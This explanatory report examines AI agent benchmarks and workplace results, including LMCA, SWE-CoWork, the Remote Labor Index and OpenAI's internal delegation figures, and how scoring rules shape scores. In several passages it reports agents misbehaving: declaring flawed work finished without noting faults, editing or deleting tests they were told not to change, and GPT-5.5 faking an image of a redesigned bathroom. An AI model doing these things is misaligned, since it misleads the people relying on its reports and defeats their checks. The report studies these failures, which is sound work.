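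LMCA has 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate each argument on seven dimensions, including how central it is to the position, how strong it is and whether it is correct, and a model then rates the same arguments. For example, a text might claim that burying nuclear waste is wrong because future people can't consent to it. One objection might be that future people can't consent to any of the alternatives either. Another might be that burial is expensive, which could be true but doesn't address consent.

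Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The score measures whether the model puts the arguments in a similar order with similar spacing. If the experts gave three arguments 20, 50 and 80 points and a model gave them 10, 25 and 40, the model would still score 100. Even ideal ratings would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are somewhat inconsistent.

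*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example, whether it ever rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone. DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the others for 20% each. The highest realistic score is 91, assuming at most 85 on LMCA and 100 on each of the others. The best model as of August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024.

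Scores on the parts of the index rose to very different levels. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were well below the ceiling. DTBench and LMCA both include decision theory, but only DTBench has settled answers, while LMCA relies on expert opinion. This pattern fits Wei's rule, but the tests may also differ in difficulty.

Cooper and colleagues report that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments in LMCA, and the totals imply that more than half have only one rating. A high score therefore largely means that a model agrees with one researcher. However, the experts agree with each other much more than models agree with them, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than personal taste. The index also does not measure whether models can come up with good arguments of their own.

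### Todd's case that judgement is only running late

In a December 2026 essay, Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check, but thinks it is only a couple of years behind on them and catching up. METR's comparison of computer use with mathematics is an example, because a 50-fold gap in time horizon amounted to a lag of only two years.

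Todd cites progress on several tasks that most people would call hard to check. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match human experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027, so two forecasts for the same benchmark can differ by half a year or more. Models have also improved at commenting on researchers' notes about AI alignment, a task graded by people.

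Todd cites a benchmark for research taste that asks a model to design experiments, for example to find the best way to adapt a model to a certain job. It measures the skill by how little computing power the designs need to reach a given performance. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026, when AI research at Anthropic was also speeding up.

In law, Todd cites a benchmark of realistic agent tasks from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd takes the March figure from a leaderboard labelled version 1 and the November figure from one without that label, so a change in the test may explain part of the rise. Legal skill may also have improved gradually, even though the score jumped from zero. If a task counted as complete only when an agent met 20 independent requirements, raising its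 success rate on each from 80% to 91% would raise the share of completed tasks from about 1% to about 15%. GPT-6.2 still fails most of the tasks, and a lawyer would have to identify which ones.

Todd also cites evidence beyond benchmarks. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January, but four months later he described agents doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. About a fifth of books in 2026 were more than 25% AI-generated, and they brought in about a tenth of revenue. That is fast growth from almost nothing in 2023, but these shares imply that such books earned less than half as much per book as others.

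Todd argues that progress has been broad because checkability is a matter of degree. Developers can use the same training techniques on tasks that are harder to check, though it takes longer, and models also generalise from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast. If so, four more years of current trends would probably produce AI that is better than people at many hard-to-check tasks. This could happen much sooner if someone discovered algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Todd considers finding such algorithms a checkable task, since a researcher can quickly test whether a new one learns faster, and thinks the discovery could come in as little as a year.

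### Whether a benchmark can measure judgement

The obvious reply to Todd is that tasks with scores are the easier ones to check, because measuring progress on a task requires checking the results. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* compares this to searching under a streetlight. Researchers can run a benchmark quickly and repeatedly only if it consists of clean tasks with a definite end, so it leaves out much of what makes real work difficult.

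Todd quotes a definition of research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The research-taste benchmark mainly tests experiment design, because it supplies the problem and a measure of success. In METR's research task, Mythos 5 went wrong when it had to decide what to measure, a step the benchmark leaves out.

Coding offers a direct comparison because tests can check only part of a piece of work. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, and its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Even within one field, better test results had not brought equal improvement in the qualities a reviewer looks for. The models are now old, and the maintainers of dotnet/runtime have since accepted about two-thirds of an agent's changes, so the gap has probably narrowed.

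The streetlight objection applies less to tasks that people grade. METR's evaluation designs have no automatic score, and few developers would have had reason to train specifically for them, yet the ratings rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. That rise is some of the better evidence for Todd, although METR's result is usually cited as a failure of judgement. The human ratings of creative writing are weaker evidence. Readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but people comparing short passages may favour smooth writing that wouldn't hold their interest for a whole book.

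### When targeted training passes for transfer

Rising scores in law could come from gains on checkable tasks carrying over, or from companies training their models on legal tasks. A benchmark makes the second explanation more likely, because it gives developers a target and a way to score attempts. METR (2026) points out that anything a program can grade can become a practice environment. Companies already train models extensively in such environments, so a new benchmark will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones used in training.

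The same can happen with philosophy. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes using its method to develop reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. If developers do this, LMCA scores could rise quickly because models will have practised on similar arguments. The improvement might be real and useful, and Cooper and colleagues built their benchmarks partly to encourage it, but it would be no reason to expect models to get better at mediating between neighbours.

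This matters less to Todd's forecast than to the fourth premise. Todd argues that AI will get better at most tasks, which could be true under either explanation. The fourth premise holds only if gains in narrow domains carry over by themselves. If each field requires its own environments and rubrics, agents will spread first to fields where many customers pay well for similar work, such as law and finance. They could take years to reach a small field with unusual standards, even if its tasks are no harder.

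*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* treats "hard to verify" as a label for many unrelated problems. A commenter on the essay expects AI to automate hard-to-verify tasks much sooner when the only difficulty is the expense of checking them. A company can pay more lawyers to grade contracts, but more reviewers couldn't establish today whether a research programme will prove important in ten years.

For some tasks, the practice material may not exist yet. The writer Tom Reed argues that in most fields outside coding, the data for superhuman AI will only become available once companies use AI throughout the economy. For example, a company can't simulate customers' reactions to a new kind of product without already knowing what they want. Algorithms that learn from fewer examples, which give Todd some hope, would help where data are scarce, but they still need some data. However, agents that already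 work for customers produce such data every day, so the shortage might slow progress without stopping it.

The length of the delay depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a forecasting model, built with help from Claude Fable 5.2, that splits research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which researchers can check by running the large one. The second is judging whether what they measured has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, enough to take an average researcher to about the top one in 700, the model predicts AI that outperforms the top human experts by June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, enough to reach the top third, the date moves to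 February 2029. These rates are assumptions, so the 20-month difference shows how much the forecast depends on the second rate but isn't evidence of what that rate will be.

Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if agents' judgement improves. His research found that agents doing open-ended research had limits in creativity and judgement, but he doesn't base this prediction on those limits because developers may soon overcome them. He thinks people will be able to delegate anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to put into words. For example, a lawyer might delegate every document in a case and still have to notice that the client really wants to settle.

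## How agents do on whole assignments

A whole assignment combines many small tasks and often requires finding out first what the client or employer wants. Researchers have tested agents on assignments that range from editing a spreadsheet with complete instructions to doing the regular work of a research institute. The best scores range from 98% down to under 8%, partly because some assignments are harder and partly because researchers count success differently.

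### Office tasks with complete instructions

Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and the files to edit. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only by clicking and typing. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus scored 100% on 50 tasks and lost points only on the two that involve following a drawn line. The firm had built the tasks as a benchmark but found no fair way to make them hard enough to show which of the top models uses a browser best.

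Operating a computer was recently one of agents' weakest skills. In METR's 2025 comparison of fields, agents were far worse at it than at software tasks, partly because they often clicked in the wrong place. On the 52 office tasks, Opus 5.5, Terra and three other models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the leading models still lose come from misreading the screen. Agents' competence has therefore spread from code to office software in about a year and a half, although the result can't show whether their coding skills transferred or they were trained separately on office software.

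The agents were much worse at detecting whether their work was complete. Their instructions were to stop once they believed it was. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, so their reports would have alerted a user to only about one flawed attempt in eight. Running the task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

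Working through a browser is also expensive. When Artificial Analysis let the agents edit the same files with code, the top models scored two to three points higher, and the cost of an Opus attempt fell from $2.90 to $0.94. A company would mainly want a browser agent for software that agents can't operate with code.

### When colleagues hold the requirements

The benchmark *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts a coding agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. Its 101 assignments come from 101 real software projects. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours, a project board, documents and old chats to work with (Cornelißen, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, 2026). On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code across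 60 files.

The company is also realistically messy. Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some documents describe plans the team has rejected, and others contradict the chats. Colleagues may pass a question on to someone else or ask the agent to wait. At the end, private tests check the new features and check that the old ones still work. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

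GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests of new features and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained roughly 2% of the requirements they held.

To find out how much of this came from poor communication, the researchers reran Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, with the complete requirements at the start. The models, software and tests were the same, so the difference in scores measures what the agents lost by having to find out what to build. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points, and Astra passed almost 79% of the tests. But the number of completed assignments didn't change, so these agents would fail nearly all the assignments even if they gathered requirements perfectly.

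Opus 5.5 lost requirements at several stages, according to the records of its work. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it didn't follow up, though it still had hours left. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew about but hadn't implemented properly. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests. In one project, it declared the work complete while its notes listed eight open problems.

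Many of these failures happen because agents lose track of things, and a better harness might prevent some of them. Ordinary software could remind an agent of unanswered questions or reject a final report while the agent's list still has open items. Disobeying instructions would be harder to prevent this way. In 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code.

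One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, and nobody has checked whether real colleagues would answer the same way. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test built around a small organisation, warns that simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or patient than people. Other features of such tests make them harder than ordinary work. CoworkerBench includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. In SWE-CoWork, the work ends with a handover note, whereas a real team would review a 3,000-line change and send it back for corrections.

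### Why steady gains can stay hidden

Astra's two results, 63% and 8%, describe the same work, and the gap between them comes largely from the arithmetic of the two scoring rules. If an assignment has 20 requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one, its average score with partial credit equals that chance. Under an all-or-nothing rule, its chance of completing the assignment is that number raised to the 20th power. The calculation resembles the one for long tasks with many steps, except that the requirements don't have to be met in sequence.

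| Success on each requirement | 5 requirements | 20 requirements | 50 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Suppose that each new version of the agent halves its failure rate on single requirements, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. With 20 requirements, the share of completed assignments rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. This share starts near zero, leaps, and then rises more slowly, although the agent improves by the same factor each time. We therefore can't conclude from a score near zero that progress has stalled, or from a leap that it has accelerated.

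Other tests of coding agents show the same gap without simulated colleagues. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents scored 78.1% on average in Stripe Evals, a benchmark of payment software, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. The formula gives this gap for about five independent requirements.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tests agents on changes that working engineers requested in large, unfamiliar programs. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Yet on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its runs. This standard is stricter than completing a task once, and the tasks were chosen because they were difficult for current models.

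Real requirements are rarely independent, and in SWE-CoWork this made a large difference. Astra's test score of 63% and completion rate of 8% would fit assignments with five or six independent requirements. The formula then predicts that Astra would complete about 28 assignments if its test score rose to 79%, but at that score it still completed 8. The additional passes must have gone mostly to assignments where something else still failed. If most assignments contain one part that the agent can't do, improving the rest won't finish them, and the expected jump in completed assignments will come only when the agent can do that part.

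### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work would satisfy a paying client. Its developers are the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

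Three human reviewers compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, with 94.4% agreement. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

| Results published | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
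| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest score, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5. The score comes from comparisons that Anthropic published with the model, in which GPT-6 Astra scored about 20.8%.

In June, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) described the index as Scale AI's new benchmark and reported that the best score had "barely moved". Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, told the magazine, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump", but the best score almost quadrupled within weeks.

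All-or-nothing scoring can explain much of the surprise. If every project had 20 independent requirements, the four scores in the table would correspond to success rates of about 83%, 85%, 91% and 96% on each requirement. There was also direct evidence that agents were improving while nearly every project still failed. Reviewers had compared agents' work with each other's as well as with the freelancers', and the Elo scores (chess-style ratings) that Scale Labs calculated from their choices had been rising steadily.

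Part of the July increase came from a better set-up. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models worked in Claude Code or Codex for up to 24 hours, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5. The model mattered too, since Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with the same harness as Fable 5, though it had a third of the budget.

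At launch, reviewers found that 46% of failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Some had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. By July the work looked much better but often still fell short. Asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced an attractive image, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Such small faults are enough to fail a project, and a client in the field would notice them.

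The best score has doubled about four times in a year, a pace that can't continue because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that requires talking to the client, physical labour or months of waiting for results, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of jobs.

The projects also raise doubts about using time horizons to predict success outside software. Agents fail more often on METR's tasks as the time a person would need increases, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stays flat or rises slightly. Agents could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A client therefore can't use a 40-hour time horizon on software tasks to predict whether an agent can handle a two-hour music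 project.

### Professional work that a program can grade

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, designed *Agents' Last Exam* to cover as many professions as possible without needing human judges. More than 250 experts contributed projects from their own work, many of which had taken days or weeks. Each of the 1,490 tasks, which span 55 fields, must end in something a program can check. For example, reproducing an existing game qualifies because a program can compare its maps and characters with the original's, but "Design an RPG game with monsters" doesn't.

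The best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the tasks and 8.6% of those in the hardest tier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed none of the hardest tasks. PYMNTS reports an average of 2.6% for all systems on that tier, while the paper's abstract reports less than 1%. Tasks had to be entirely correct to count, so these scores, like the early Remote Labor Index scores, don't reflect partial progress. They also predate GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models. The Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, so the Berkeley scores may also have risen a lot.

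Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands, but less than 50% on even the easiest tier of the Berkeley exam. All the Berkeley tasks are checkable, so agents' difficulties with professional work aren't limited to matters of judgement. Many of the tasks require specialised programs, such as those for 3D design or video effects, and combine clicking with writing code. Sun and colleagues argue that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with automatic grading. If so, the exam could help agents spread into these fields.

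RealReplicaBench tests a single field, online trade, in more depth. A team at Alibaba's international marketplace drew the benchmark's 107 tasks from about 1.6 million conversations between customers and the marketplace's agent. The tasks include listing a yoga mat for sale, planning a shipment from Dongguan to Dallas and settling disputes over returned goods. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes one of them in detail in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*.

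Dana, a purchasing manager, comes back from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a laptop-stand project forward that day. The specifications changed over time and are spread over ten emails. The agent has to find the cheapest qualified supplier out of 20, though some suppliers write from several addresses and others have nearly identical names. It also has to flag three suspicious emails that ask for payments to a new account, draft a reply and schedule a meeting. A program then runs 23 groups of checks on the mailbox, calendar and summary, and the agent scores zero if it gets one answer wrong.

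In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed 65 of the 107 tasks (60.75%), more than any other model, and most models completed fewer than half. If every task had 23 independent groups of checks, Opus 5 would have needed to pass each group about 98% of the time to reach this score. When Alibaba's team replaced the standard harness with its own, which it had built for online trade, the number of models that completed more than half the tasks rose from two to six. A company that invests in a harness for its own work could therefore get better results than the models did in these tests.

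The blogger also discusses Tencent's E-Bench, which has 323 tasks in a game, a music service and a meeting program. Kimi K3 did best, averaging 73.8% over three runs and completing 58.8% of the tasks in all three. If its failures had been random, it would have completed about 40% in all three, so its successes were fairly repeatable. A user could learn by trial which of these tasks to give it.

### Comparing finished documents

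OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations (*ShellBench*, 2026). Experts choose the version they prefer without knowing which one a person produced. Models can look much better by this method than on a checklist, because the professional work they are compared with may also have flaws.

Suppose a professional and an agent both have a 95% chance of meeting each of a document's 20 requirements, and an expert prefers the version with fewer mistakes. The agent would win or tie 66% of the time, although only 36% of its documents would have no mistakes. If the agent's chance of meeting each requirement were only 90%, it would still win or tie 39% of the time, although only 12% of its documents would have no mistakes. The comparison is fair if the alternative to using an agent is an imperfect professional. But it includes only the number of mistakes, and the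 agent's may be more serious or harder to find.

The Remote Labor Index also compares agents with professionals, so that method can't be the only reason agents do better on GDPval. Many of the Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or music. A client can reject a video for one missing scene, while an expert choosing between two documents may still prefer the one with a missing paragraph.

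*APEX-Agents* (2026) falls between the two. Teams of professionals, assigned roles such as partner or associate, carried out entire projects. The benchmark's 480 tasks in investment banking, law and consulting are based on the resulting files, and each would take a professional one to two hours. On the current leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%.

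In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to come with real usefulness. But they think high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. In all three benchmarks, someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files.

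### Why the scores disagree

Different models lead different tests, but Opus 5.5 has taken several of them. Its scores show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What the agent starts with | How the work is scored | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | A brief and the files to edit | Program, partial credit | 98% |
| APEX-Agents | The files of a finished project | AI judge with a list of criteria | 73.5% |
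| ExpertCrowd-SWE | A short request and an unfamiliar program | Mostly program, partial credit | 67.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | People, accept or reject | about 21.3% |
| SWE-CoWork | A short note and 26 colleagues | Program, every test must pass | 6.9% |

With partial credit, its score on SWE-CoWork would be 63.8%, close to its score on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The scoring rule lowers the result far more than the missing information does, since supplying all the requirements raised test scores by only 16 points for the two models that received them. Partial credit suits someone who plans to finish the work personally, if the missing parts are easy to find, while all-or-nothing scoring suits someone who wants to hand over an assignment and use the result unchecked. For someone who will check the work but can't trust the agent's report of what it finished, the agent's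 usefulness is somewhere between the two scores.

The choice of judge can also more than double a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models' work. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. To judge the work properly, it would have had to operate the professional software that agents struggle with. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and the fakery was evident only from the 3D model, which was misshapen and unfinished.

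The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for following progress, but better-looking work made its estimates too high. CoworkerBench's reviewers similarly found that its AI judge erred by being too lenient. Programs avoid this problem when there is an exact answer, but they can't assess whether an advertisement looks amateurish. The Remote Labor Index therefore still pays people to look at every project, which limits how often it can test new models.

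### Doing an employer's regular work

Epoch AI tested agents on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it uses for people. The agents had to gather context and choose their tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier attempt in February, an Epoch researcher found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

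Hong found that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees, as did the other four models in the test. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had more than doubled its predecessor's July score on the freelance index, which covers commissioned projects. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, so its findings may be no more applicable to an insurance office than those from SWE-CoWork. Its results nevertheless resemble those from the coding tests, in that the agents met around two-thirds of the requirements and still needed a supervisor to find the ones they missed.

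## What happens when agents are put to work

Whether an agent saves or loses its user money depends on what it costs to check the work and what happens when a mistake gets through. An agent can save money while completing fewer than half of its tasks, or lose money despite completing 95% of them.

### When an agent pays for itself

Suppose a person does a job for $120, and one attempt by an agent costs $5. Someone checks the result for $20, and if it is wrong, a person does the job by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected cost in dollars is:

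5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 120

This is less than $120 when p is above 25/120, or about 21%. If checking costs $100, p has to be above 105/120, or about 88%. If nobody checks and each error costs $5,000, the expected cost in dollars is 5 + (1 − p) × 5,000, and the agent saves money only when p is above about 98%.

| Arrangement | Agent pays above | Cost at 46% success | Cost at 90% | Cost at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
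| $20 check | 21% | $90 | $37 | $26 |
| $100 check | 88% | $170 | $117 | $106 |
| No check, errors cost $5,000 | 98% | $2,705 | $505 | $55 |

The agent's price has little effect on the success rate it needs. With a $100 check, even a free agent would need to succeed 83% of the time. Halving the cost of the check instead would lower the threshold to 46%. At 99% success, skipping the $100 check and accepting an occasional $5,000 error is cheaper, but a $20 check is still worth making.

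Real checks also miss faults. If the $20 check catches nine faults in ten and each missed fault costs $5,000, the success rate at which the agent saves money rises from 21% to 84%. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People make mistakes too, which strengthens the case for using an agent. If the person in the example made a $5,000 error once in a hundred jobs, the average cost of doing the job by hand would be $170, and an unchecked agent would save money from a success rate of just under 97%.

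### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how often agents succeed at the real work its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the latest figures, from November. In October, agents needed no human help to complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

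Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. At the prices in the example above, with a $20 check, delegating would reduce the cost of a task from $120 to $50 for the first kind of work and to $115 for the second. Even within software, where agents are supposed to be most dependable, the savings from delegating therefore depend heavily on the type of task.

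These success rates are estimates. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified past tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the rates. For example, if 20 tasks in 100 were uncertain and agents completed 46% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures.

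The researchers also chose what to delegate, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed. If they delegated only the two kinds of task above, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a quarter to half would raise the success rate from 39% to 52%, even if agents got no better at either kind. Such a shift may have happened, because monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers were also delegating more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that delegation works better than it did, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved.

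An agent that fails on its own can still be useful if someone corrects it along the way. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If a six-hour task needs three interventions of ten minutes each, the researcher saves five and a half hours, as long as noticing the problems doesn't take much longer than fixing them.

The researchers evidently find the agents worthwhile. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells agents, but few people would give that answer about a tool that wasted their time. The same researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra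 and the researchers credited those to people, but they said that Codex had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Measures of activity are much weaker evidence of usefulness. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work, which is not the same as having three extra researchers. Ten agents pursuing the same bad idea would raise the figure as much as ten agents pursuing good ideas.

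### Whether benchmarks overstate what agents do at work

The futurist Ramez Naam compared the internal data with METR's time horizons and concluded that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. For the same models, this horizon was 33 times the one in OpenAI's own data and 41 times the one in Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

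The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents completing almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The table shows METR's curve fitted to OpenAI's two success rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its task-length band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
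| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is rough, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the October result is close to Naam's. The table also reproduces Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than the forecasts. At 50% success, however, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than METR's recent 3.6 months and faster than its older figure of seven. Whether agents appear to be getting better at OpenAI's work therefore depends on which success rate is used.

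One of the three objections Naam considers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert. The conversion does add error, but the gap doesn't depend on it. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of just over an hour for the older Claude Opus 4.6, about five times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. Some evidence supports this. A commenter on Todd's newsletter noted that Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to make about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of the company's AI research that Claude led grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the figure can't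 be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Claude also supplied some of the ratings.

However, even if Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that can't explain the gap between what benchmarks predict for OpenAI's models and what OpenAI's own data show. Anthropic's lead would matter only if its agents worked as well in its offices as benchmarks predict. A 33-fold difference would require a lead of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace, but the two companies' best models are about level on Epoch's index. Naam's complaint that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data is fair, and until it does, nobody outside the company can determine how well its agents work there.

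The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, such as getting an idea to work when it turns out to be wrong. If a fifth of delegated tasks were like that, even a perfect agent could never exceed 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be meaningless. Removing the impossible tasks would raise OpenAI's October horizon in the table from 16 minutes to 33 if they made up 15% of the total, and to 77 if they made up 30%. So impossible tasks could plausibly account for half of Naam's gap, but they would have to be very common to account for most of it.

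Differences in whose time is counted may explain as much as any of these objections. METR's human times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in its own test. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its systems, a task estimated at 2 hours 13 minutes could take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours. The upper end matches the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. At 50% success, this could therefore account for much of the difference between the benchmark and workplace results.

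This weakens Naam's case that the benchmark trend is wrong, but the practical warning still holds. The shorter figure is more useful for planning because an employer saves the time of its own experienced staff, not an outsider's. The figure can be even shorter outside software. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Google's experience also fits the more modest reading. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of the company's AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that this is not significantly speeding up the whole process.

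### Where companies use agents and how closely they watch them

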